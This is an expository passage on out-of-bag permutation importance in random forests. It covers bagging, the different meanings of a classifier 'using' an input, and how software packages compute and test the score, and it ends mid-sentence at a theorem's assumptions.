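# Out-of-bag permutation importance as evidence of which inputs a classifier uses

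## Bagged trees, out-of-bag samples and what "using an input" can mean

Out-of-bag permutation importance ranks the inputs of a classifier made of many decision trees. Breiman (2001) introduced it in *Random Forests*, along with the random forest classifier. For each tree, the method shuffles one input at a time across the rows of data the tree did not train on, and measures how much the error rises. Analysts often read the ranking as a list of the signals the classifier uses, but "uses" can mean at least four different things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

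### Growing a single tree

The data are a table in which each row is a case (a patient, say), one column holds the outcome, and every other column is a feature. In classification, the outcome is a class, such as "died" or "survived". A classification tree is a set of yes/no questions about the features, where each answer leads either to another question or to a predicted class.

The tree-building algorithm starts with all the rows in one group. For each feature, it tries every place where it could cut the values in two and scores each cut by how well it separates the classes. The best cut across all features becomes the first question, and the algorithm then repeats the search inside each of the two new groups.

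The usual score is the Gini impurity, which equals 2p(1 − p) for a group in which one class has share p and the other 1 − p. Biau and Scornet (2015), in *A Random Forest Guided Tour*, explain it as how often a row would be mislabelled if its label were drawn at random in proportion to the classes in its group. A group with only one class scores 0 and an even mix scores 0.5. The best cut is the one that most lowers the average impurity of the two groups it produces, weighted by their sizes.

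Cutler's lecture slides, *Random Forests for Regression and Classification*, show a small tree for 155 hepatitis patients, 32 in one class and 123 in the other. Before any split, the impurity is 2 × 0.206 × 0.794, or 0.328. The tree first splits on whether the patient's protein value is below 45.43. That puts 34 patients on one side (25 of the smaller class, 9 of the larger) and 121 on the other (7 and 114). The weighted impurity falls to 0.170, so one split on one feature removes nearly half of the impurity.

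The tree then splits on alkaline phosphate, but only for patients whose protein is between 26 and 45.43. The companion slides, also titled *Random Forests for Regression and Classification*, conclude from this that importance in a tree is local, meaning that alkaline phosphate affects predictions only for patients in that range.

Statisticians call this kind of search greedy, because it takes the best cut available now and never goes back. The tree therefore doesn't show when another cut was nearly as good. In another of Cutler's examples, which predicts a number for prostate cancer patients from two measurements, the best first cut on one measurement leaves a squared error of 61.76 and the best cut on the other leaves 68.09, so the tree records only the first.

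Greedy search can also miss features that predict the outcome only as a pair. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, give the standard case, in which two features are independent coin flips and the outcome is 1 exactly when they differ. The two features together determine the outcome, but neither predicts it alone, so no first cut looks better than any other.

### Bagging and the rows it leaves out

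Trees are sensitive to small changes in their training data. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) reports that removing a random 2–3% of the data could produce a quite different tree with almost the same test error.

Bagging (short for "bootstrap aggregating") exploits this. As *Bagging Predictors* (Breiman, 1996) describes it, the method draws n rows at random from a table of n rows, putting each row back after drawing it, and grows a tree on the result. It repeats this perhaps 50 times, then gives a new case the class that most of the trees choose. On seven data sets of moderate size, 50 bagged trees lowered the error rate of a single tree by between 6% (diabetes, from 25.3% to 23.9%) and 43% (heart attacks, from 4.9% to 2.8%). Most of the gain comes early. On simulated waveform data, the error was 29.1% with a single tree, 21.8% with ten trees, 19.4% with 25 and 19.3% with a hundred.

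Because every row goes back after each draw, some rows turn up two or three times in a tree's sample and others never do. The chance that one draw misses a particular row is 1 − 1/n. The draws are independent, so the chance that all n of them miss it is

(1 − 1/n)^n

which is 0.349 for 10 rows, 0.366 for 100 and 0.368 for 1,000. The limit is 1/e, about 0.368, since the logarithm of the expression, n × ln(1 − 1/n), tends to −1 as n grows. So about 37% of the rows play no part in building any given tree. These are the tree's out-of-bag (OOB) rows, and each tree has its own set.

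The 37% figure is specific to this way of sampling. Breiman also tried samples twice as large as the table, which leave out only about 14% of rows, and found no gain in accuracy. Some forests instead draw fewer than n rows without replacement, so the analyst chooses the share left out.

OOB rows provide a test of the classifier without extra data. For any row, some of the trees trained without it, and those trees can vote on its class as if it were new. In the companion slides' example, a row is out of bag for 339 of 1,000 trees, of which 283 vote for class 1 and 56 for class 2, so the OOB prediction is class 1. Doing this for every row and counting the mistakes gives the OOB error. Breiman cites his earlier experiments, in which this estimate was as accurate as one from a separate test set as large as the training set.

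Each row's OOB vote comes from only about a third of the trees, and smaller votes are wrong more often, so the OOB error is somewhat too high unless the forest is so large that adding trees no longer helps. OOB rows are also new to the tree but come from the same table, so they share any quirk in how someone collected it. This second limit probably matters more in practice.

### Random forests, and why nobody can read one

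Bagged trees tend to resemble one another because they all search the same features in largely overlapping rows. A random forest adds a second source of randomness. At each node (each point where a tree splits the data), the algorithm draws a few features at random and looks for the best split among only those. The number of features it draws is called mtry. Biau and Scornet give the square root of the number of features as the usual recommendation for classification, which is about 8 for a table with 60 features. When mtry equals the full number of features, the forest is simply bagging with unpruned trees, according to *Random Forests: some methodological insights* (2008).

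Breiman had a theoretical reason for wanting less similar trees. He proved that a forest's error on new data is at most ρ(1 − s²)/s², where ρ is the average correlation between trees, not between features. The strength of the trees, s, is the average gap between the share of votes for the right class and the share for the most popular wrong one. He thought the bound was probably loose but a helpful guide. On sonar data with 60 features, he varied mtry from 1 to 50. Beyond about 4, the strength stopped growing while the correlation between trees kept rising. The error was lowest at an mtry of roughly 4 to 8 and then rose gradually.

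A forest can be much more accurate than a single tree. In Breiman's essay, the error on a set of distorted printed letters falls from 12.4% for one tree to 3.4% for a forest. But a forest is much harder to interpret. In the late 1970s, Breiman showed a room of Colorado judges a tree he had grown to explain delays in criminal trials. One split singled out District N, and on his way out he heard one judge tell another that he had known those guys were dragging their feet. Nobody could read a forest that way, so Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and forests an F.

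A forest is hard to understand by reading its trees. Cutler prints six trees for the hepatitis patients. All six split on protein, at values from 45 to 50.5, but only four split on alkaline phosphate and one on age. A typical forest has 500 such trees, grown until nearly every leaf contains a single class, and a prediction is a tally over 500 different paths. Counting how often a feature appears does not help much either, because a split near the bottom of a tree may affect two or three rows, while the first split affects all of them. This makes it appealing to ignore the trees' structure and measure how the error changes when a feature's values are wrong.

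### Features that overlap

A school wants to predict which pupils can read a certain page aloud without help. Its table has each child's age, date of birth and shoe size. Two features are correlated when knowing one helps in guessing the other. All three are correlated here, since older children have bigger feet.

Features are redundant when two or more of them carry the same information about the outcome. Age and date of birth are an extreme case, because if every child takes the test on the same day, each can be calculated exactly from the other. Shoe size is a proxy feature. It doesn't affect how well a child reads, but it predicts reading quite well across a whole primary school because it is correlated with age.

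Shoe size is also redundant once the school has a child's age, but age still adds a good deal if the school already has shoe size. This redundancy depends on what else is in the table. If age and date of birth are removed, shoe size may become the best predictor left.

Such pairs also occur naturally in real tables. In the hepatitis data, Breiman found that two of the 19 features, numbers 12 and 17, were highly correlated. A forest with either one alone had an error of 14.3%, and a forest with both did no better. Predicting that every patient survives gives an error of 20.6%, and the forest with all 19 features gives 12.3%, so either feature alone achieves about three quarters of the full forest's reduction in error. Breiman's conclusion that a single feature, either of the two, provides virtually all of the predictive capability slightly overstates this.

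### Four things "the classifier uses this input" can mean

Someone who says that a classifier uses shoe size may have any of these in mind:

- (a) The classifier's output changes when shoe size changes.
- (b) The classifier's accuracy depends on shoe size.
- (c) Shoe size holds information about reading that no other feature in the table holds.
- (d) Shoe size affects reading in the world.

Claims (a) and (b) are about one trained model. Claim (c) is about the data, regardless of the model, and claim (d) is about causes.

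Assessing (a) requires only the model. Raskutti and colleagues define the corresponding kind of irrelevance strictly, requiring the output to be the same function of the other features everywhere, including at combinations of values that never occur. Assessing (b) also requires rows with known outcomes. *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (2024) calls (b) model reliance, the extent to which a model relies on a feature for its predictive performance.

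If a classifier's accuracy depends on a feature, its output must change with that feature. But the output can change without affecting accuracy. In the vote of 283 to 56 above, a hundred trees could switch from class 1 to class 2 without changing the prediction. Also, (b) is about the trained model, so it doesn't imply that a classifier trained without the feature would do worse. That classifier might have learned to get the same information from other features.

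When inputs are redundant, the ones a model uses can differ from the ones that add information about the outcome. Suppose two features are identical and the outcome equals either of them, an example that Raskutti and colleagues work out. One model predicts with the average of the two features, and another reads only the second. Their predictions agree on every row that could occur, so no amount of such data can distinguish them. Yet changing the first feature from 0 to 2 while holding the second at 0 moves the averaging model's output from 0 to 1 and leaves the other model's output unchanged. Neither feature holds any information that the other lacks, so (c) is false of both. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) points out that in practice, when inputs are correlated, a measure of added information may count a feature as redundant even though the model uses it in its predictions.

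People often confuse claim (c) with the weaker claim that the feature alone tells us something about the outcome. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) distinguishes association with the outcome from association with the outcome given all the other features. Shoe size has only the first kind of association. Each coin flip in the pair has only the second, because it is useless for predicting the outcome on its own but essential in combination with the other flip.

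An input's causal effect on the outcome can also differ from what it adds to the prediction. Suppose the school also records how many books each child borrows from the library. Good readers borrow more, so the number may well hold information that nothing else in the table does, even if the borrowing is only a result of reading well. Or suppose that reading to a child at home helps only by enlarging the child's vocabulary, and that the table includes a vocabulary score. Then the hours of reading aloud affect the outcome but add nothing to the prediction. Raskutti and colleagues show that simple association and causal effect agree when someone assigns the feature's values at random, as in a trial, but few of the tables that people feed to random forests come from trials.

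Early on, Breiman wrote in reply to a discussant of his essay that the meaning of "important" had puzzled him on and off for quite a while, and that the idea still had no satisfactory theoretical definition. His software computed importance anyway, so we need to ask which of the four claims the resulting number supports.

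## How the out-of-bag permutation score is computed

The permutation score is the rise in error after shuffling a feature. Computing it requires no retraining, because the software runs the altered rows through the existing trees. Several formulas go by this name, and a common one works tree by tree. Its steps are easy to follow in the C code that Liaw and Wiener (2002) wrote for randomForest, a package for the statistical language R.

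### One tree at a time

For each tree, the program does the following:

1. Run the tree's OOB rows through it and count the errors.
2. Pick a feature and shuffle its values among those rows, leaving the outcome and all the other features in place.
3. Run the altered rows through the same tree and count the errors again.
4. Subtract the first count from the second and divide by the number of OOB rows.
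5. Put the true values back and move on to the next feature.

At the end, the program averages each feature's results over all the trees. In symbols, tree t has Nₜ OOB rows and gets Wₜ of them wrong, or Wₜ(j) of them after the shuffling of feature j. With T trees,

per-tree score of feature j = (1/T) × Σₜ [Wₜ(j) − Wₜ] / Nₜ

A score of 0.05 means that the average tree makes five more errors per hundred rows.

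In a made-up example from the school that wants to predict which pupils can read a page aloud, one tree first separates pupils under 7 from the rest and predicts that everyone aged 7 or over can read. Its only other split divides the younger pupils by shoe size, predicting that those with a size of 29 or more can read and those with smaller sizes can't. Eight pupils are OOB for this tree.

| Pupil | Age | Shoe size | Can read? | Prediction | Shuffled shoe size | New prediction |
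|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 27 | no | no | 32 | yes (wrong) |
| B | 6 | 28 | no | no | 27 | no |
| C | 6 | 30 | yes | yes | 28 | no (wrong) |
| D | 6 | 31 | no | yes (wrong) | 30 | yes (wrong) |
| E | 8 | 30 | yes | yes | 33 | yes |
| F | 8 | 32 | yes | yes | 31 | yes |
| G | 9 | 33 | yes | yes | 30 | yes |
| H | 9 | 31 | no | yes (wrong) | 31 | yes (wrong) |

The tree makes two errors with the true shoe sizes and four with the shuffled ones, so shoe size scores (4 − 2)/8 = 0.25. Shuffling could have changed only the predictions for A to D, because the tree does not use shoe size for older children.

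A different shuffle could give a different score. Averaged over every possible shuffle, shoe size, a proxy for age, scores 0.19 on this tree and age scores 0.125, even though the tree splits on age first. Age matters only for A and B because the tree predicts "yes" for anyone with a shoe size of 29 or more, whatever their age.

The software normally shuffles once per tree and relies on having hundreds of trees to average out the randomness of the shuffles. For regression forests, randomForest can repeat the shuffle within each tree, but the package's manual, *Breiman and Cutlers Random Forests for Classification and Regression* (Breiman, Cutler and colleagues, 2024), says that this makes the estimate only slightly more stable and is not very effective.

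The school's table also has dates of birth, but this tree never splits on them. Shuffling them can't change its predictions, so the tree contributes exactly zero to that feature's score. Liaw and Wiener's code skips the shuffle in such cases but still divides by the total number of trees. If shuffling a feature lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points in each of 100 trees, and the other 400 trees don't use it, the feature scores 1 point. It would get the same score if shuffling lowered accuracy by 1 point in every tree. A tree can also be more accurate with the shuffled values by chance, in which case its contribution is negative.

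The same counts can give a score for a single row, using only the trees for which that row is OOB. In Cutler's example, 10% of those trees misclassify the row. The error rate rises to 11% with one feature shuffled and to 35% with another, so this row's classification depends much more on the second feature. Liaw and Wiener's code counts an extra error when a tree switches from one wrong class to another, so these single-row scores can be too high if there are three or more classes.

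### Shuffling as random routing

A shuffled value can affect a row's path through a tree only where the tree splits on that feature. At such a split, the row takes the branch that matches the value of a randomly chosen OOB row. In the school example, two of the eight shoe sizes are below 29, so each younger pupil goes to the small-feet side with probability 2/8, whatever their real shoe size. This probability includes the shoe sizes of the four older pupils, even though they never reach the split.

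For example, the first split of the hepatitis tree, used on its own, misclassifies 16 of the 155 patients (9 of the 34 with low protein and 7 of the rest), an error of 10.3%. Suppose, for simplicity, that all the patients are OOB. After protein is shuffled, each patient has a 34/155 chance of going to the low side, and on average 52 patients are misclassified. The error rises to 33.5%, so protein's importance score is about 23 percentage points.

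Someone without protein measurements could put every patient in the larger class and be wrong only 20.6% of the time. Using the protein values lowers that error by about 10 points, but shuffling them raises the tree's error by 23 points because the tree still splits on protein as if the shuffled values were correct. The permutation score can therefore be much larger than the accuracy we would lose without the feature.

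Shuffling also raises the error more in the smaller class (from 22% to 78%) than in the larger one (from 7% to 22%). The overall score mostly reflects the larger class, but Liaw and Wiener's code keeps a separate score for each class, which would show this difference.

Ishwaran (2007), in *Variable importance in binary regression trees and forests*, defined importance using random routing because shuffling proved too complex to analyse in detail. A row follows its true path down the tree until it reaches a split on the feature. At that split and every later one, including splits on other features, it goes left or right at random, with equal probability.

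One of the paper's reviewers pointed out that this method can make a useless feature look important. If all the features available at a node near the top of a tree are useless, the tree has to split on one of them, and the coin tosses would then override all the good splits beneath it. Ishwaran replied that when there are many useless features, few trees in a forest would have such a split on any given one, so averaging over the trees should mostly remove the effect. He had also tried tossing the coin only at splits on the feature itself, which avoids the problem, but he found that version was also too hard to analyse.

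Other software has variants closer to shuffling. *Conditional Permutation Importance* (Debeer, Hothorn and Strobl, 2025) describes a method from the R package party that leaves the feature's values unchanged and shuffles the left-or-right assignments at each split on that feature.

With any of these methods, splits near the top of a tree matter most. Ishwaran points out that the number of rows reaching a node falls exponentially with depth. If only 5% of the OOB rows reach any split on a feature, shuffling that feature can't change more than 5% of the tree's predictions.

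### Why the score uses OOB rows

Fully grown trees classify nearly all their own training rows correctly, partly by memorising them. Suppose the school's table also has locker numbers. Near the bottom of a tree, a split on locker number may happen to separate the last reader in a group from the last non-reader. That split is always right for the training rows, so shuffling locker numbers among those rows can only make its predictions worse, and a useless feature gets a positive score.

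On the out-of-bag rows, the same split is no better than chance. Shuffling the locker numbers corrects about as many predictions as it makes wrong, so the score is close to zero on average.

A separate test set would also solve this problem, but it would leave the forest fewer rows to learn from. Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests* (MDA, or mean decrease accuracy, is another name for the permutation score), say that this often hurts accuracy. With OOB rows, the forest can still train on the whole table. Bénard and colleagues also proved that, for regression forests that draw rows without replacement, OOB error estimates the error on new rows well. For a table of any fixed size, the expected gap between the OOB error and the error of a forest trained on one row fewer shrinks at least as fast as 1/T, where T is the number of trees.

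Each tree's test set is small, though. With 155 patients, a tree has about 57 OOB rows, so one changed prediction moves its result by nearly 2 percentage points. This is another reason to average over hundreds of trees.

### Five versions of the score

Breiman's original description differs from the per-tree formula. In section 10 of *Random Forests*, he shuffles each feature among a tree's OOB rows as above, but saves the predictions until the forest is finished. He then compares the winner of each row's OOB vote with the true class. The score is the percentage increase in the error rate, so a rise from 4% to 12% gives 200%. A tree's mistake affects the score only if it helps change the outcome of a vote.

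Breiman's 2002 software manual describes calculating the rise in error for each tree separately and then averaging over the forest, and Liaw and Wiener's code uses the same method. Bénard and colleagues call this the Breiman-Cutler version and credit it to the 2001 paper. They acknowledge that the paper gives no formula, but say it seems clear that this was the method. However, Section 10 of the paper describes using the trees' combined vote, so the per-tree version comes from the later software.

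The forest-vote version is named after Hemant Ishwaran and Udaya Kogalur, who wrote the R package randomForestSRC. It computes the error of the trees' combined OOB predictions, once with the true values and once with the shuffled ones, and subtracts the first error from the second. Bénard and colleagues define it for regression, where the forest averages its trees' predictions. The versions' names are misleading, because this one is the closest to Breiman's 2001 description. For classification, it is almost exactly the same, except that he reported a percentage increase instead of a difference.

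A fourth version measures the drop in the average margin after shuffling. A row's margin is the right class's share of the votes minus the largest share for any other class. Breiman called the average margin strength. Minitab's *Methods and formulas for the model summary in Random Forests® Classification* gives an example in which a row of class A is OOB for 100 trees, of which 87 vote for A, 9 for B and 4 for C. Its margin is 0.87 − 0.09, or 0.78. If ten votes moved from A to B, the margin would fall to 0.58, even though the forest would still classify the row correctly.

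With two classes, the margin score is about twice the per-tree score, as long as the trees have similar numbers of OOB rows. This is because the margin is twice the share of correct votes, minus 1, so it falls by twice as much as that share does.

The fifth version needs a separate test set. The whole forest predicts every test row, first with the true values and then with one column shuffled, and the score is the difference between the two errors. All the trees use the same shuffled column, whereas in the OOB versions the column is shuffled separately for each tree, so a single row gets different wrong values in different trees.

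This can change the result a lot. Suppose every tree in a large forest uses only one yes/no feature and is always right, and 70% of the rows have a "yes". After shuffling, each row gets a "yes" with probability 0.7. A tree is then wrong on 30% of the true "yes" rows and 70% of the others, so its error rises from zero to 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, which is the per-tree score.

About 70% of the trees vote "yes" on every row, so the forest gets all the true "yes" rows right and all the others wrong, which gives a score of 0.30. The margin version gives 0.84. The test-set version gives 0.42 because all the trees make the same mistakes. Breiman's percentage increase is undefined here because the error started at zero.

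Forest-level scores seem to be more direct evidence that a classifier's accuracy depends on a feature, because the classifier is the forest. The per-tree score describes an average tree, which can be much less accurate than the forest. On the congressional data below, Breiman reports an error of 7.4% for single trees and 4.1% for the forest. But a forest-level score stays at zero if permuting a feature shifts many votes without changing any row's predicted class, so it may miss features that the trees use quite a lot. Bénard and colleagues show that the versions can rank features differently and approach different quantities as the table grows, yet analysts use them interchangeably.

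### Which software computes which

Bénard and colleagues read the code of four packages, each with roughly half a million users in 2020. The table combines their findings with information from the packages' manuals and Minitab's documentation.

| Software | Permutation score | Settings that change the result |
|---|---|---|
| randomForest (R) | Per-tree | Divides by the standard error unless the user turns this off |
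| ranger (R) | Per-tree | Does not divide by the standard error unless asked |
| randomForestSRC (R) | Per-tree, forest-vote or in between | Shuffles only on request; works in blocks of ten trees by default; also accepts a test set |
| scikit-learn (Python), as of 2021 | Separate test set | The user chooses the test rows |
| Minitab | Margin-based | |

Scaling is on by default in randomForest, but the ranger manual, *A Fast Implementation of Random Forests* (Wright, 2024), lists it as off by default. These two per-tree packages can therefore report very different numbers for similar forests. Both can also produce casewise scores.

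In *Package {randomForestSRC}*, Ishwaran and Kogalur explain that they replaced shuffling as the package's default method to save computing time. The default is now "anti" importance, which sends each row the opposite way at every split on the feature. In the toy forest above, this would make every prediction wrong and give a score of 1. Ishwaran and Kogalur warn that "anti" importance may be less accurate than shuffling when one class is much rarer than the other. The package also has a "random" option, which sends rows left or right at random only at splits on the feature, much like the version that Ishwaran had found too hard to analyse.

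Users who ask for shuffling still have to choose a block size. According to randomForestSRC's *Fast Unified Random Forests for Survival, Regression, and Classification (RF-SRC)*, a block of one tree gives the per-tree score, and a block containing the whole forest gives the forest-vote score. The default of ten trees is a compromise, but it is probably closer to the per-tree score because only about four trees in each block are OOB for any given row. Ishwaran and Kogalur's *VIMP for Single or Grouped Variables* includes an example of the test-set version, which scores an existing forest on new rows.

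The description "permutation importance from a random forest" omits many details of how the score was computed. A report should at least give the package, its version and any settings that differ from the defaults.

### Breiman's congressional votes

Breiman applied his 2001 version to the voting records of 435 members of Congress, using their yes/no votes on 16 issues to predict whether each member was a Republican or a Democrat. He grew 1,000 trees with an mtry of 5. Vote 4 stood out because shuffling it tripled the error. He then trained a forest on vote 4 alone, and its test error was 4.3%, about the same as with all 16 votes.

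The tripled error is good evidence for claim (b) from the earlier list, that this forest's accuracy depends on vote 4. The second result shows that vote 4 alone predicts a member's party about as well as the full record does. Neither result establishes claim (c), that vote 4 holds information the other 15 votes lack. Testing claim (c) would require training a forest on the other 15 votes, and Breiman doesn't report doing that.

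The other votes must carry much of the same information. If the error started at about 4%, tripling it gives about 12%, so the forest still identified the party of roughly 88% of members with vote 4 scrambled. The low mtry probably helped. The algorithm drew only 5 of the 16 votes at each node, so vote 4 was unavailable for the first split in more than two thirds of the trees, and they had to start with a different vote. The rise in error from shuffling vote 4 therefore depends partly on Breiman's choice of mtry. In his diabetes data, a feature with a high score added almost nothing once the forest had the top-ranked one.

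## Telling a score from chance

Locker numbers have nothing to do with reading, but a forest trained on the school's table would almost never give them a score of exactly zero. If locker number scores 0.3 percentage points and shoe size scores 0.9, the school can't interpret either score without knowing how much it could have shifted by chance.

### Where the noise comes from

Luck enters through the shuffles, through the random draws that build the trees, and through which pupils happen to be in the table. With T trees and r shuffles in each tree, the variance of a per-tree score is

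V_sample + (V_tree + V_shuffle / r) / T

V_sample is how much the score from an infinitely large forest would vary from one table of pupils to another. The other two terms are the variation between trees grown on the same table and between shuffles for the same tree. Growing more trees shrinks both, adding shuffles per tree shrinks only the shuffle term, and neither affects V_sample. *Confidence Intervals for Random Forests* (2013) makes a similar distinction for a forest's predictions, between sampling noise and the "Monte Carlo noise" that comes from growing a finite number of trees.

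Suppose sampling luck has a standard deviation of 1 point and the scores of single trees have a standard deviation of 5 points. The forest's score then has a standard deviation of 1.12 points with 100 trees, 1.02 with 500 and 1.00 with 10,000. After the first few hundred trees, reducing it much further would require more pupils.

In the test-set version, by contrast, all the trees share one shuffled column, so adding trees does not average out the chance effect of that shuffle. SLDS LMU's lecture slides *Permutation Feature Importance (PFI)* address this by repeating the shuffle several times and averaging the results.

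Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, advise repeating the whole analysis with several random seeds before interpreting the scores. If the ranking changes, the forest is too small. But a new seed changes only the trees and the shuffles, so a ranking that stays the same over twenty seeds could still differ with another year's pupils.

Which kinds of luck matter depends on the claim. Claim (b) is about one finished forest, whose trees are fixed, so the analyst needs only enough shuffles and enough test rows. For a claim about how well shoe size predicts reading in general, the analyst has to allow for all three kinds of luck.

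### Why the scaled score is a poor test

By default, randomForest divides each score by its standard error over trees:

z = score / (s / √T)

Here s is the standard deviation of the single-tree scores. Breiman and Cutler suggested treating z as a draw from a standard normal distribution, so that a value above about 1.64 would be significant at the 5% level.

But the analyst chooses T, the number of trees. If a feature scores 0.2 points and s is 4 points, z is 0.5 with 100 trees, 1.1 with 500 and 2.2 with 2,000, so the feature becomes "significant" without any new data. The formula treats each tree as a fresh observation, but all the trees come from the same table, so its standard error covers only the noise that more trees would remove. Even a useless feature will usually have some chance association with the outcome in a particular table. If that association gives it a positive score, z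 will pass any threshold with enough trees.

In *Danger*, Strobl and Zeileis (2008) tested this on simulated tables of 100, 200 or 500 rows, with one informative feature out of five. They grew forests of 100, 200 or 500 trees and repeated each setting 1,000 times. The test detected the informative feature more often as the number of trees rose, but less often as the number of rows rose, and never when the table was large compared with the forest. The unscaled score rose with the strength of the feature and the number of rows, as it should.

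The result for rows is harder to explain than the result for trees. Strobl and Zeileis attribute it to the standard error, which depended more strongly on the number of rows than the score did. But each tree's score is a proportion of its out-of-bag rows, and a proportion normally varies less when it comes from more rows. The dependence on the number of trees follows from the formula alone and is enough to rule out the test.

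### Features with many categories

Suppose the table also records which of 20 streets each pupil lives on. A feature with k unordered categories can divide the pupils into two groups in 2^(k−1) − 1 ways, which is 1 way for a yes/no feature, 7 for four categories and 524,287 for 20. Street therefore has far more chances than a yes/no feature to offer the best split by luck.

Useless features with many categories appear in more trees and closer to the top than those with few. This doesn't raise their average score much, because the score uses out-of-bag rows, but it makes their scores more variable, since shuffling them changes more predictions, for better or worse. In 1,000 simulated tables of 120 rows with five useless features, Strobl and colleagues found average scores close to zero for all five, but the widest spread for the feature with 20 categories. In any single analysis, that feature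 could easily score highest.

Bootstrap sampling adds to the problem because its repeated and missing rows exaggerate the small chance associations found in any table. In a large table, the chi-squared statistic for an unrelated feature is on average about twice as large in a bootstrap sample as it should be. A test at the 5% level would then flag an unrelated two-category feature in about 17% of bootstrap samples and an unrelated 20-category feature in about 72%. Collecting more rows doesn't help, because the bootstrap sample grows with the table.

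As a remedy, Strobl and colleagues propose drawing 63.2% of the rows without replacement and building the forest with cforest, a function in the R package party. This function chooses the feature for each split with a significance test that accounts for the number of categories. To test the remedy, they made a two-category feature informative and left the other four features useless. The table shows how often the informative feature had the highest unscaled score. The column headings give the chance of a positive outcome in each of its two categories.

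| Forest and sampling | 45% / 55% | 40% / 60% | 35% / 65% | 30% / 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| randomForest, bootstrap | 19% | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| randomForest, without replacement | 19% | 40% | 71% | 92% |
| cforest, bootstrap | 32% | 65% | 91% | 99% |
| cforest, without replacement | 37% | 73% | 94% | 99% |

Picking one of the five features at random would succeed 20% of the time, so randomForest was no better than guessing when the signal was weakest. Changing the sampling alone did not help randomForest. Most of the gain came from the fairer choice of splits, and sampling without replacement added a little more once the splits were fairer. Scaling helped randomForest slightly (from 93% to 96% in the easiest case) because it partly evens out the spreads. So the scaled score can help rank features within one forest even though it fails as a test.

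The remedy is slow. On a table of 876 sites in plant RNA, cforest took 4.8 seconds without replacement and randomForest took 0.2. The remedy also produces a different classifier, so it can't show an analyst what an existing forest relies on. The new classifier may be less accurate too. In *Permutation importance*, Altmann and Tolosi (2010) used 355 viral sequences to predict which receptor HIV uses to enter cells, and the error was 21% with cforest and 13% with an ordinary random forest. The bias isn't a concern when all the features are continuous or have the same number of categories.

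### Shuffling the outcome

Another approach, used by Altmann and Tolosi, is to shuffle the outcome column, leave the features unchanged, grow a new forest and record every feature's score. Repeating this gives each feature its own null distribution, the spread of scores it gets when there is nothing to learn. The p-value is the share of null scores at least as high as the real one, or the corresponding tail area of a curve fitted to them. A 20-category feature has a wide null distribution, so it needs a higher score to be significant.

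Altmann and Tolosi tested the method on 100 simulated rows with 500 features, 12 of which were informative to different degrees. They used Gini importance, which adds up how much a feature's splits reduce impurity, rather than the permutation score. Ranking by raw score placed only the five strongest features correctly. Ranking by p-value raised this to six with 10 shuffles of the outcome and to eight with more.

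In *A computationally fast variable importance test for random forests for high-dimensional data*, Janitza, Celik and Boulesteix (2015) applied the method to the OOB permutation score, with 500 shuffles. When they counted null scores directly, close to 5% of useless features were significant at the 5% level, which is the correct rate. Fitting a normal curve to the null scores instead made the test much too strict in tables with thousands of features, probably because they are skewed.

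Each shuffle requires a new forest. Altmann and Tolosi recommend 50 to 100 shuffles, and a computer can grow the forests in parallel, but counting over 100 shuffles can't distinguish p-values smaller than 1%. Janitza and colleagues describe an alternative that shuffles one feature at a time and grows 400 forests for each, or 40,000 for a table with 100 features. *Efficient permutation testing of variable importance measures* reduces the work with sequential tests, which can stop as soon as the answer is clear. In its simulations, the tests kept the false-positive rate at the intended level and had high power.

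### Using the negative scores

In a table with thousands of genes, most features are probably useless, and their scores are a sample of what chance produces. One simple threshold is the absolute value of the most negative score. But this depends on a single feature, and it gets stricter as the number of features grows.

Janitza and colleagues build a chance distribution from all the scores at or below zero and a mirror image of the negative ones. A feature's p-value is the share of this distribution above its score. This works only if useless features are as likely to score 0.1 as −0.1. OOB scores don't meet that condition because many useless features get small negative scores and a few get large positive ones. With 100 features, the test wrongly flagged about 10% of useless features instead of 5%.

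The likely cause is that the trees share so many rows. If a useless gene happens to correlate with the disease in those rows, many trees split on it and it repeatedly scores well. Janitza and colleagues therefore divide the table in half, grow a forest on each half, score it on the other half and average the two scores. The two forests share no training rows, and the null scores become symmetric. In simulations based on five gene-expression tables, with 60 to 102 patients and 2,000 to 7,129 genes, the false-positive rate was close to 5%.

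This test needs only two forests, each grown on half the rows, while the outcome-shuffling test above needs 501. It also detected at least as many informative genes, although every method missed most of them when there were thousands of candidate genes. The test mainly requires many useless features. Janitza and colleagues urge caution when there are fewer than 200 features, strong correlations or strong signals, although it still worked in a setting with about 70 scores at or below zero. The p-values also apply only to these two forests, which may rely on different features from the forest the analyst plans to use.

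### Intervals from smaller samples

A confidence interval shows how large a score might plausibly be, which a p-value doesn't. Ishwaran and Lu (2018), in *Standard errors and confidence intervals for variable importance in random forest regression*, explain the problem with estimating this interval by bootstrapping the table, growing a forest on each new version and measuring how much the scores vary. A bootstrapped table contains duplicate rows, so a tree may train on one copy of a pupil's row and then treat another copy as out of bag.

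When a forest is grown on a bootstrapped version of a table, a row is truly out of bag for a tree only if the tree's own bootstrap sample misses every copy of that row. In a large table, a row appears l times in the bootstrapped version with probability e⁻¹/l!, and a tree's sample misses all l copies with probability e⁻ˡ. Multiplying these and adding up over l = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives 0.164, compared with the usual 0.368. In a forest of 1,000 trees, only about 164 can therefore predict a given row without having trained on it. Scoring only on truly out-of-bag rows can repair the bootstrap, but the method still needs many full-sized forests.

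Ishwaran and Lu prefer subsampling:

1. Draw b rows without replacement, where b is much smaller than the number of rows n.
2. Grow a forest on them and compute the scores.
3. Repeat this many times and find the variance of each feature's scores.
4. Multiply by b/n, because scores from the full table vary less.

For example, if scores from subsamples of 100 rows have a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error for a table of 1,000 rows is 2 × √(100/1,000), or 0.63 points. A feature that scores 1.5 points on the full table then has an approximate 95% interval of 0.26 to 2.74.

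Small forests may also score a feature too low or too high on average. The delete-d jackknife, a closely related method, allows for this by measuring how far each subsample's score is from the full-table score and multiplying the average squared distance by b/(n − b). If the subsample scores average 1.0 in this example, the standard error rises to 0.69 and the interval widens to 0.15 to 2.85. Ishwaran and Lu found the jackknife especially effective when the subsamples were a small share of the table. Both methods need many forests, but the forests are small, so the methods are practical for large tables.

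### When the score is right on average

Ramosaj and Pauly (2019), in *Asymptotic Unbiasedness of the Permutation Importance Measure in Random Forest Models*, proved that the OOB score is correct on average under certain conditions. Their theorem covers regression, where the score is the rise in squared error. It assumes that:

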